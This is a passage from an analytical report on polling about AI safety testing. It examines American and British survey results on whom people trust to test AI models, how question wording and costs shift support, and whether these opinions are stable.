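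All respondents then rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to keep the United States from falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other called for cooperation with China, possibly including common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both.

The article about staying ahead of China barely changed these answers. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, and it lowered support for more military investment. Agreement with one statement was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (the correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means perfect opposites). This is direct evidence that people can want both to compete and to cooperate, even when the pollster mentions the drawbacks.

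However, the experiment concerned weapons and surveillance, and it predates ChatGPT and the American debate over testing commercial models. The comparison group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of an additional article rather than the full effect of hearing about the race.

A newer experiment tested how much people value safety when other features of a policy also vary. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people, including 2,012 Americans, in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between proposals with randomly varied features (a conjoint experiment). Each proposal put safety or innovation first, relied on government or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

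Across the seven countries, people chose about 56% of the proposals that put safety first and 44% of those that put innovation first. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as the effect of either other feature. Respondents in the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety.

The gap is smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%, partly because of how researchers calculate it. In some pairs, both proposals had the same objective, so a preference for safety could not affect the choice. If the computer drew each feature independently, that would happen in half the pairs, and respondents would have chosen the safety proposal in about 62% of the others (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 62% = 56%). Respondents also had two other features to consider, whereas Gallup asked only about safety rules and speed.

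Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not about releasing frontier models. They also did not describe the safer proposals as costing more, causing delays or benefiting China. No published experiment appears to have varied these drawbacks in a question about pre-release testing.

### Costs that pollsters have left out

Respondents lose nothing by agreeing to "slower" development and can imagine whatever delay seems tolerable, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept a specific delay. This objection applies to the largest figures in this section, Gallup's 80% and Quinnipiac's 86%.

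A Politico poll on data centres shows how much a specific price can reduce support. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the centre would add $5 to the respondent's monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

Support for testing might hold up better than support for data centres. Only a plurality backed data centres even before pollsters mentioned a cost, and their noise and power use affect neighbours directly. Developers would bear the immediate cost of testing, and customers might never notice their share. But the poll shows that a small cost can change people's answers, and pollsters have not named any amount when asking about AI tests.

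Pollsters could easily specify the length of the delay, since Trump's June order and the American AI Security Act both use 30-day periods. They could randomly ask some respondents about a one-month delay and others about six months or two years, then see where support began to fall. They could make the China question just as concrete, for example by telling half the sample that a Chinese company would release a similar model during the review.

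Lost medical benefits are harder to put into a fair question, because nobody knows which delayed model would have helped to find a treatment. But leaving them out favours testing, because pollsters often describe the dangers vividly, as AIPI did with bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and describe the benefits of faster AI only as "innovation" or "progress". A question that mentioned an earlier cancer drug as well as a bioweapon would give respondents a more difficult choice.

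More detail would not necessarily reduce support. Some of the 23% who chose faster progress in Demand Progress's poll may have imagined oversight that held up new models for years, and might not object to a 30-day review.

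## Whom do people want to do the testing?

More Americans want independent experts to test AI than want the government or the companies to do it. Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's spring 2025 poll, 72% of adults said independent experts should run safety tests before AI systems are released, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should.

Those shares add up to 157%, so respondents could name more than one tester. At least 20% and at most 48% of adults named both experts (72%) and the government (48%). At least 9% named both experts and the companies. This last group may want developers to test their own models and outsiders to check the results.

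Respondents could add a tester without dropping another, so their omissions are informative. About half of adults did not name the government, and nearly two-thirds did not name the companies.

People also seem to separate testing from writing the rules. When Gallup asked who should create rules for AI, 54% named the government, 53% wanted companies to work out a shared set, and only 16% would let each company write its own. But 37% accepted companies testing their own systems. Some people may find a company's own tests useful even if they don't want the company to decide what counts as passing.

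### Experts lead when pollsters offer them

Other polls also put experts first, though they asked about broader jobs than testing. In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside the government and the AI industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, each drew 21%, and 17% of respondents trusted none of the options.

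Experts led by 15 points, but about half of Americans did not pick them even with three choices. Regulating also includes making and enforcing rules, which private experts normally have no power to do, so some people who would welcome experts as testers may have thought them unsuited to regulate.

A much larger survey found a similar order. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. It found that 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies and 15% for AI companies, the lowest of any institution in the survey. Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent testing, so the result for experts suits its policy, though the result for AI companies is unfavorable to it.

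In the same survey, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. At least 51% (71 − 20) therefore wanted government involvement but did not say they trusted the federal government with these decisions.

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. It asked who should decide whether and how to develop AI that matches skilled human experts, and asked the same about AI that far exceeds them. For both, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

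The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) notes that regulators were a very close second to international scientific organisations. But about half of adults favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation, so a single option for scientists would probably have finished well ahead of regulators.

The ranking also varied with what people knew about AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores ranked technology companies first, while those with the highest scores preferred the two kinds of scientific organisation. But frequent users of AI and people who called themselves knowledgeable were also more open to company involvement.

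### When there is no independent option

When polls don't offer experts as an option, people mostly choose the government over the companies. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 62% preferred government-led safety standards, 24% preferred company-led ones and 14% were unsure. AIPI specified that companies would evaluate their own compliance under company-led standards. Some of the 62% might have chosen an independent body if AIPI had offered one.

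Another question in the survey described "light-touch oversight", in which the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and step in mainly after problems occurred. Only 20% chose this over a formal government review. Gallup found higher support, 37%, for testing by each company, probably in part because its respondents could name other testers too. Together, the polls suggest that around a fifth to a quarter of Americans would leave testing mainly to the developers, while others would accept self-testing as one check among several. This estimate is rough because the polls were a year apart and AIPI interviewed only likely voters.

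When AIPI asked about CAISI, 64% supported establishing the federal testing office by law, 17% opposed it and 20% were unsure. Independents were less sure than members of either party, with 57% in favour and 29% undecided. AIPI did not ask people to choose between testers, so someone could support a permanent government office and still want independent experts to do most of the testing.

Verasight asked the same month who should prevail when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Of those polled, 49% chose the government and 35% were unsure. The companies were chosen by 16% according to Verasight's data page, or 15% according to the full results. Only the option for the companies included a reason to choose it, that they "understand the technology better than regulators", so any bias in the wording probably favoured them.

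In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 58% of adults under 30 wanted the government to have the final say, compared with 44% of those aged 50 to 64. The younger group was also much less likely to be unsure (22% against 42%). Among people who took a side, about three-quarters in each group chose the government.

People who gave the government the final say could still want a university laboratory to examine a model, with officials deciding only what to do about the laboratory's findings.

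### The dispute over Anthropic's models

Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge if "the model" was safe. More people chose the government (30%) than Anthropic (14%), but 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The published question does not name the model, but Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) says the survey ran while Anthropic and the government were fighting over the safety of a new model.

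This was almost certainly the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, six days before the survey began, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order came three days after the models' launch and that Anthropic called it disproportionate.

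Among people who chose one of the two, 68% trusted the government more (30 ÷ 44). The two were in a dispute, so some respondents may have been saying which one they supported rather than which was better at judging safety.

The question also left out other testers who had already examined the model. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. In the same survey, 89% of respondents supported requiring review by independent evaluators, but an independent evaluator was not among the options for settling this case.

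### Why companies sometimes outrank the government

Polls by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, found more trust in companies than in the government. In August and September 2025, 56% of respondents trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% technology companies and 35% the federal government (Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action*, 2025). In another Fathom survey, run from 29 January to 4 February 2026 (Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*), 71% trusted experts, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials (Fathom's *AI Governance*).

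The table lists these results alongside the polls described above. In every row with more than one answer per person, respondents could express trust in both the government and the companies.

| Poll | Job in question | Number of answers | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Run safety tests | Several | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Govern AI | Several | 56% | 35% | 50% |
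| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Make decisions about AI's development and use | Several | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Fathom, January–February 2026 | Govern AI | Several | 71% | 51% (agencies), 37% (elected officials) | 61% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Lead on safety standards | One | No such option | 62% | 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Have the final say in a dispute | One | No such option | 49% | 15% |
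| Navigator, October 2026 | Regulate AI | Up to three | 48% | 33% (a new agency) | 21% |

Fathom's order may be unusual partly because people can have some confidence in a company's expertise without wanting it to overrule officials. That would explain why companies did well in Fathom's poll, where people could express trust in several institutions, and badly when AIPI and Verasight made people choose between them. But Anthropic's respondents could also express trust in several, and they still put companies last.

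The label may also affect people's answers. Fathom asked about technology companies, which include phone makers and online shops, while Anthropic and Navigator asked about AI companies. An older survey shows that people can trust a general category more than its members. In June 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI had YouGov ask 2,000 adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to manage AI in the public's interest. Each respondent rated five organisations drawn at random from a list of 15. "Tech companies" had the confidence of 41%, but every big company named in the survey scored lower, and Facebook came last.

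The 2018 survey is also a useful baseline because it predates ChatGPT and the current debate over testing. Only 26% of respondents had confidence in the federal government to manage AI, 15 points fewer than had confidence in technology companies. Fathom found the same 15-point gap in 2025. The questions differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but low trust in the federal government on AI predates Trump's second term. The majorities for government oversight in AIPI's survey therefore probably reflect doubts about companies policing themselves more than trust in officials.

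Answers can also depend on which part of the government a pollster names. In a separate 2018 question about who should be trusted to develop AI, the US military got 49%, close to university researchers (50%) and well ahead of the federal government. In Fathom's 2026 poll, federal agencies led elected officials by 14 points. Respondents may picture a laboratory scientist when asked about "government experts" and a politician when asked about "government control".

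The order of trust has held through three polls, as Fathom says, but its claim that the trend is strengthening is less certain. Between the 2025 and 2026 polls, trust in experts rose 15 points and trust in companies rose 11. Trust in federal agencies in 2026 was 16 points higher than trust in the federal government in 2025. Trust in such different institutions is unlikely to have risen that much in five months, so changes in the questions, the answer options or the sample may account for part of the increase.

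### International testers

International bodies rank first in some polls and near the bottom in others. "International scientific organizations" were the top choice in the Future of Life Institute's survey, but only about a fifth of respondents chose international bodies in Navigator's and Anthropic's surveys. Navigator gave the United Nations as an example, which may have made people think of diplomats rather than scientists.

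*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analysed another question from the RAND survey that asked about American leadership in AI. The survey asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. They could choose one of seven answers, which included the US government, a foreign government, private firms and two kinds of partnership, but not independent experts.

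"None of the above" was the most popular answer. More than half of the people who chose an institution picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between the government and business. People who considered monitoring AI more important were more likely to choose the multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as meaning that respondents had no opinion or preferred not to answer, but it could equally mean that they distrusted everyone on the list. In Navigator's poll, 17% trusted none of the options for regulating AI, and about one in five of Bryson Gillette's respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

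International oversight is also less popular when pollsters mention that the United States would have to cede control. In Fathom's 2026 poll, that condition lowered support for international cooperation from 47% to 34%, according to Axios. People might object to giving a foreign tester access to unreleased American models for the same reason, although this would involve ceding much less control than an international agreement on how models are developed.

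### Party and the president

Trust in the government as a regulator of AI depends partly on who is president. The Pew Research Center asked about it in 2024, under Biden, and again in February 2026, under Trump. The table, from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), gives the share of adults who had little or no confidence. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

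| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | All adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

Overall confidence in the government hardly changed, but Republicans became more confident than Democrats. Most Republicans were still sceptical. Other stable totals could hide similar shifts, such as the roughly constant share of voters who told Fox News that they lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI. Among the nationalities compared, Americans had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*.

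Each party's opinion of companies shifted in the same direction as its opinion of the government, but by less. Democrats may have come to see the large AI developers as allies of the administration. Pew's figures are not enough to test that explanation, but they show that Democrats who lost confidence in the government did not simply transfer it to the industry.

AIPI's results fit this reading. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to support testing by government experts, but more likely to choose the government over company-led standards (67% to 61%). Democrats may distrust Trump's officials and still prefer them to companies judging themselves. Verasight found that 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans would give the government the final say.

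Republicans favored the government more when the question named a company in conflict with it. They trusted the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, compared with 30% to 14% among all adults. Verasight says Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic, despite the administration's prominent role in the conflict.

Making CAISI permanent was about equally popular in both parties. Part of the appeal may have been the supporters' argument in the question, that testing would be consistent "regardless of who is in office". Democrats may have wanted to protect CAISI from Trump, and Republicans to protect it from his successor.

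Fathom reported consistent support for independent experts across party lines. But *AI Topline* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found partisan differences in trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, even though opinion on AI itself was not polarised. Its findings came from a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. Calling a tester a "scientist" might therefore raise more partisan suspicion than calling the same person an "independent expert".

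### What "independent" leaves open

Pollsters rarely explain what would make a tester independent. Gallup asked about "independent experts" and Verasight about "independent, third-party evaluators". Navigator specified experts outside both the government and the AI industry, but that description could still include a consultancy that earns most of its income from AI developers.

Several kinds of tester could call themselves independent, and people who support independent testing may disagree about which of their conflicts of interest matter. A university laboratory might depend on developers for research grants or access to their models. A non-profit might take no industry money but campaign for stricter rules. A commercial auditor might lose a client by reporting a dangerous flaw.

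The limited evidence suggests that many people may want academics to do the testing. When Bryson Gillette asked adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, university researchers ranked first, and non-profit researchers were also among the top choices. Company executives ranked much lower. Bryson Gillette's report does not mention commercial auditors among the trusted sources, though the companies that signed the White House Accord could well hire them. The poll also asked about guidance, not audits, so it is only weak evidence of whom people would choose as testers.

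The 2018 survey suggests that people can trust an organisation with industry ties. The Partnership on AI, an association founded by large technology companies, was among the more trusted organisations to manage AI, alongside scientific bodies. But many people were unfamiliar with these organisations, and about one in five respondents answered "don't know". Some of those who did give an answer may have been judging by a reassuring name and a short description.

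None of these pollsters asked who should pay an auditor, whether a developer should be allowed to choose its own auditor, or whether the auditor should be allowed to sell the developer other services. A search for polls on auditors' pay and conflicts of interest found none. People who support independent testing may therefore not support auditors hired by the companies they examine.

Many Americans suspect the industry's motives. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought AI companies designed their proposals for regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought the aim was mainly to protect the public. An auditor paid by the developer might face similar suspicion. But companies also pay the accounting firms that audit their finances, so people might accept the arrangement for AI if the auditor had to follow strict rules.

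The closest polling on licensing comes from Fathom, which described a system in which the government would authorise private organisations to verify that AI systems met safety criteria. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, 67% had a positive impression of the idea and 17% a negative one. Fathom takes no corporate donations, but it promotes this system and publicised its polling while state lawmakers were considering bills to create one (*Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*).

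Respondents judged the whole package, so the 67% does not show how much they value the licence itself. Verification would also be voluntary under Fathom's plan. Some respondents may have liked government-approved auditors but wanted every leading developer to use one, and others may have liked the plan because companies could decline.

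## Do people hold settled views on AI testing?

Most Americans seem to have a fairly stable preference for caution with AI, but their views on particular ways of testing it look much less settled. Someone who tells a pollster that AI models need outside testing may have thought so for years, or may have had no opinion until asked. Survey researchers call the second kind of answer a non-attitude. The most direct check would be to ask the same people the same question about testing twice, which no pollster appears to have done.

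### Answers that vary almost at random

The political scientist Philip Converse made non-attitudes a central problem in the study of public opinion, using a survey that interviewed the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had flipped a coin. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, reports correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 between answers given two years apart, where 1 would be a perfect match.

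Converse doubted that so many people had really changed their minds. National totals barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, although real changes of mind should accumulate. He proposed that some people held a fixed opinion and the rest answered at random. If 30% have a fixed opinion and 70% pick a side at random, half of the 70% will repeat their earlier answer. Together with the 30%, they make up the 13 in 20 he observed (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65).

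Converse could test this model. If it was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. This held almost perfectly for a question on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, on which fewer than one in five voters seemed to have a real opinion. Other questions fitted the model less well, perhaps because a few people had changed their minds.

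Later researchers reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the changing answers to the questions. A person whose opinion has not changed can still answer a vague question differently each time, and Christopher Achen concluded in 1975 that this was the main source of the instability. Smith finds good evidence that many survey answers do not reflect a real opinion, but he doubts that people divide neatly into those with opinions and those without. He suggests a range from no opinion, through weak and changeable opinions, to firm ones.

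### Opinions on laws that don't exist

Other researchers tested whether people would give opinions on laws they knew little or nothing about. In a 1980 study that Smith describes, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about an invented law, and 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion.

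Many of these people had some reason for their answers. One of the obscure bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation, but some respondents assumed from its name that it would curb inflation. They supported it because they wanted lower inflation, though they had no view on the bill itself.

People could easily reason the same way about an AI testing bill, saying yes because they want AI to be safe and assume the bill would make it safer. However, about two-thirds of the people in these experiments said they had no opinion, while only 16% were unsure about the testing bill in AIPI's June 2026 survey. AIPI also explained what its bill would do, so its respondents had more information than a name.

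More people admit to having no opinion when a poll makes it easy to do so. Schuman and Presser found that offering "don't know" as an option typically raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 points. In a similar 1978 experiment, in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, the share rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. Polls on AI testing that don't offer this option, such as Verasight's, therefore probably count some people with no opinion as supporters.

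### Answers built from whatever comes to mind

John Zaller, a political scientist who built on Converse's work, thought that unstable answers often came from people with mixed feelings. In his account, people pick up arguments from the news and from conversation, and keep those that don't clash with their outlook. They then answer poll questions based on whichever of these ideas come to mind at the time. Someone who distrusts both AI companies and federal officials might support government testing after reading about a security breach and oppose it after a frustrating visit to a government office.

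People can have a real preference about testing and still change their answers from one interview to the next. Suppose that 7 in 10 of the ideas a person might think of favour testing, and that they answer based on the first one that comes to mind. They would give the same answer in two interviews only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% if they answered by flipping a coin. If 9 in 10 ideas favoured testing, the figure would be 82%. A poll of many such people can still show which way they lean.

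Zaller's account also helps explain why wording and question order matter. A question that mentions bioweapons brings different ideas to mind than one that mentions red tape.

### Signs of weak opinions

Americans are much less sure how the government should regulate AI than whether it should. In February and March 2026, only 1% of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents were unsure whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Even among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 28% had no answer. Similarly, 56% of Verasight's respondents had no opinion on the dispute over Anthropic's models.

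Some people who say they are unsure have mixed feelings rather than no opinion. In a national election survey from 1956, about a third of those who took no side on policy questions chose "not sure, it depends", while about six in ten said they had no opinion. In a later survey on wind energy, 45% of the "don't know" answers came from people with mixed feelings (Smith). The 16% who were unsure in AIPI's poll could include people who had weighed the bill's benefits against slower innovation and could not decide.

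Most Americans probably know little about how developers or government experts test AI models, though no major poll appears to have quizzed them on it. The best available evidence is how much people say they have heard about AI. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, 31% said they had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, and 35%, including half of independents, said the same about concerns over its use.

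People often answer poll questions about issues they know little about. In a 1950s study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 62% and 83% of people who did not know a basic fact about an issue still gave an opinion. But Smith points out that such opinions can be genuine. A person might oppose a higher minimum wage on principle without knowing the current rate. Someone can likewise want outsiders to check AI models without knowing what the checks involve, but would have little basis for judging whether 30 days is long enough.

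### What Annenberg found when it asked twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center re-interviewed 1,241 people in summer 2026, about four months after their first interview, and calculated how closely their second answers matched their first.

| Subject | Correlation between the two interviews | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| How often the person uses AI | 0.66 | 1,237 |
| AI's expected impact on the United States | 0.64 | 1,089 |
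| How much the person has heard about AI | 0.56 | 1,240 |
| New data centres in the person's area | 0.55 | 1,241 |

Based on the squared correlations, people's winter answers account for 41% of the variation in their summer answers about AI's impact and 30% of the variation in those about data centres. So most people who were pessimistic in winter were still pessimistic in summer, but many had changed how strongly they felt or switched sides.

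Opposition to local data centres grew by about 12 points between the interviews, so the correlation of 0.55 reflects real changes of mind as well as careless answers. If everyone had moved by the same amount, the correlation would have been 1, because it measures only whether people keep their positions relative to one another.

Some of the change in people's answers probably also came from the answer options. How often someone uses AI is a matter of fact, but people's reports of it were hardly more stable than their views on AI's impact. Some people's use of AI may have changed by summer, but others may have wavered between "a few times" and "many times". This fits Achen's argument that questions can make people look more changeable than they are.

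Annenberg's correlations are higher than Converse's, but that does not show that opinions on AI are firmer than opinions on policy were in the 1950s. Annenberg's interviews were four months apart, compared with two years for Converse's, and Converse used a different formula. The 0.64 correlation is also based on only 1,089 people, probably because Annenberg left out anyone who was unsure in either interview. Including them would probably make opinion look less stable.

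Neither wave asked about testing. The closest question was on regulation, and Annenberg published no correlation for it, but its results allow a rough estimate of how many people changed their answer. Annenberg gives a confidence interval of −0.3 to 7.1 points for the average individual change, and such an interval widens as more people switch. If weighting widened it as much as it widened the survey's overall margin of error, about 27% of people switched within four months, with around 15% moving into the "too little" group and 12% moving out. About 44% would have switched if everyone had answered at random in the same overall proportions. Opinion on regulation was therefore far from random, but a sizeable minority changed their answer.

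### What people say after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation deals with weak opinions by giving people information before asking what they think. Its surveys therefore measure what Americans think after a short briefing, which may differ from what they would say without one.

In the summer 2025 survey, which took about 20 minutes, the Program for Public Consultation led 1,202 adults through these steps:

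1. A briefing explained what AI is and named possible benefits, such as new medicines and earlier detection of tumours.
2. It then described present problems, such as biased decisions and stolen data. It also mentioned that some experts feared AI could escape human control and that others thought this exaggerated.
3. Respondents read about two ways to regulate. The government could act only after a product had caused harm, or it could try to prevent harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.
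4. They read the proposal to require tests for AI that makes important decisions about people.
5. They rated ten arguments, alternating between support and opposition, with an opposing argument last.
6. They read the proposal again, rated how acceptable it was, and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

The Maryland researchers had given 3,610 registered voters almost the same briefing and arguments in February 2024 (Program for Public Consultation, *Survey on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The table gives the share who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

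| Argument, in the order shown | Side | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs and chemicals | For | 86% | 83% |
| The government should wait for evidence of a problem, because caution hurts innovation | Against | 51% | 60% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | For | 84% | 84% |
| Industry can set standards and test faster than the government | Against | 59% | 64% |
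| A faulty program wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | For | 87% | 84% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | Against | 56% | 62% |
| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | For | 87% | 82% |
| Companies will fix problems because they don't want to lose customers | Against | 49% | 59% |
| AI programs treat minorities, women and older people worse | For | 81% | 77% |
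| Federal officials would build their own biases into the tests | Against | 66% | 69% |

Many respondents saw merit on both sides, as Zaller's account would predict. In 2025, 84% found the benefit-fraud argument convincing and 69% said the same of the argument about biased officials, so at least 53% found both convincing. But respondents found the case for testing stronger, with 33% to 47% rating each supporting argument "very convincing", compared with 19% to 25% for each opposing one.

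All five opposing arguments convinced more people in 2025 than in 2024, by 3 to 10 points, while four of the five supporting arguments convinced fewer. Yet support for the proposal barely changed, from 81% to 79%. The 2025 sample included adults who were not registered to vote and came from different online panels, which may explain some of the shift in ratings. But a sample that was simply more agreeable would have rated both sides' arguments higher. Many people seem to find an opposing argument convincing and still support the proposal, which suggests that their support depends on more than these arguments.

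### Does the briefing create the support?

Whoever writes the briefing and chooses the arguments can steer the result. As in 2024, experts from each side checked the material, but the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not name them. The questionnaire cites sources for some arguments, including the Center for Data Innovation, which had published principles for regulation that would not harm innovation. In 2025 a majority found each opposing argument convincing, so the arguments can't have been obvious straw men.

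Even so, the five opposing arguments given to respondents on testing left out a major objection. None mentioned China or the loss of American leadership in AI, although the Maryland researchers' announcement began with the White House's AI Action Plan, which opposed regulation on the grounds that it would keep the United States from becoming dominant in AI.

The two sides also got different kinds of arguments. Supporters could cite people forced from their homes by a faulty program and patients refused treatment by insurers. Opponents had general statements about innovation, markets and bureaucracy, but no story of someone who suffered because a useful program was delayed. The example of drug testing also appeared in the briefing, before either side had made its case.

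A later survey suggests that these choices did not create the majority. In February 2026, the Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults about similar proposals, describing them in a sentence or two and presenting no arguments.

| | February 2024 | July–August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments shown | Ten on testing | Ten on testing | None |
| For a test before use: everyone | 81% | 79% | 78% |
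| Republicans | 76% | 84% | 78% |
| Democrats | 88% | 81% | 82% |
| Independents | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| For government audits of programs in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |

Support for testing was almost the same with and without the briefing. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys were months apart, and the 2026 question mentioned a "government-designed test" but no third party. It would have been fairer to show the arguments to a random half of one sample. But if the briefing had pushed many people into supporting tests, support should have been noticeably lower without it.

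Support for audits may depend more on explanation. When asked only whether to "allow the government to audit" programs already in use, 74% agreed. When a longer version of the question explained that companies would have to fix any problems, 78% agreed. The 4-point difference could be chance, but it would also make sense if some people were unsure what an audit would achieve until it was explained.

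Support for testing also shifted within the parties, although the total held steady. Republicans were 12 points less supportive than Democrats in 2024, 3 points more supportive in 2025 and 4 points less supportive in 2026. The change of president may have affected the 2025 figures, as it affected trust in the government to regulate AI. The Maryland researchers also interviewed different people each time, which may account for some of the shift and makes it impossible to tell from their figures how many individuals kept the same view.

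### A general wish or a particular scheme?

In the 2025 survey, all six proposals drew between 74% and 80% support. They included testing AI programs before use, labelling deepfakes and banning weapons that fire without a human decision. Support was similar for very different policies, which suggests that many respondents were applying a general view that someone should keep AI in check. The people who backed the Monetary Control Act were applying their dislike of inflation in much the same way.

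That general view looks fairly settled. It drew similar support in three surveys over two years and held up against five opposing arguments. People also don't simply agree with any rule they are offered, since voters in AIPI's survey rejected a ban on more powerful AI by about three to one when they could choose guardrails instead.

Results are similar across proposals partly because of how the proposals were selected. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports on surveys of 19,564 adults in competitive states and congressional districts, where support for a government-designed test ranged from 71% to 85%. Most of the policies came from bills in Congress, and the researchers chose them because earlier polls had found majority support in both parties. The series is therefore good evidence that support for testing extends across the country, but it can't show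 how Americans would react to AI proposals that divide the parties.

The Maryland questions also fixed many details in advance. The 2025 proposal let either the government or an approved third party run the tests, so people who strongly preferred government testing and people who strongly preferred third-party testing could both support it. It covered programs that decide on loans and jobs, and did not specify how long a test could take or who would pay for it. A lawmaker could fairly cite the 79% as support for checking such programs before they do harm, but not as evidence of what people think about 30-day reviews of frontier models or auditors hired by developers.

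## What do people in Britain, the EU and other countries want?

About four in five British adults support compulsory safety tests for AI, and nearly nine in ten want the government or regulators to be able to stop a harmful product. Polls covering the EU, Canada, South Korea and Australia have found wide support for a regulator or unease about the pace of AI, which are related to support for testing but distinct from it.

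Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests some frontier models before their release. But it cannot declare a model too dangerous to release or force a company to change one, as TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* explains. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Two years later, after a change of prime minister, it had still not introduced a bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. British pollsters are therefore asking much the same question as American ones, whether tests that companies now accept voluntarily should become compulsory.

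### Support for compulsory tests in Britain

Most of the British polls come from organisations that want stricter rules. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) summarises a YouGov survey done for the group, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), written with the Alan Turing Institute, covers AI more broadly. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a later poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which argues for binding regulation and employs Parker as an associate director.

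*AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Internet Watch Foundation, which fights child sexual abuse material online. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) analyses a YouGov survey for Diffusion, a research group that relied on philanthropic funding for the project.

| Source | Dates | Sample | What the pollster asked about | Result |
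|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 25 Oct–24 Nov 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | Power for the government or regulators to stop the use of a seriously harmful product | 88% important |
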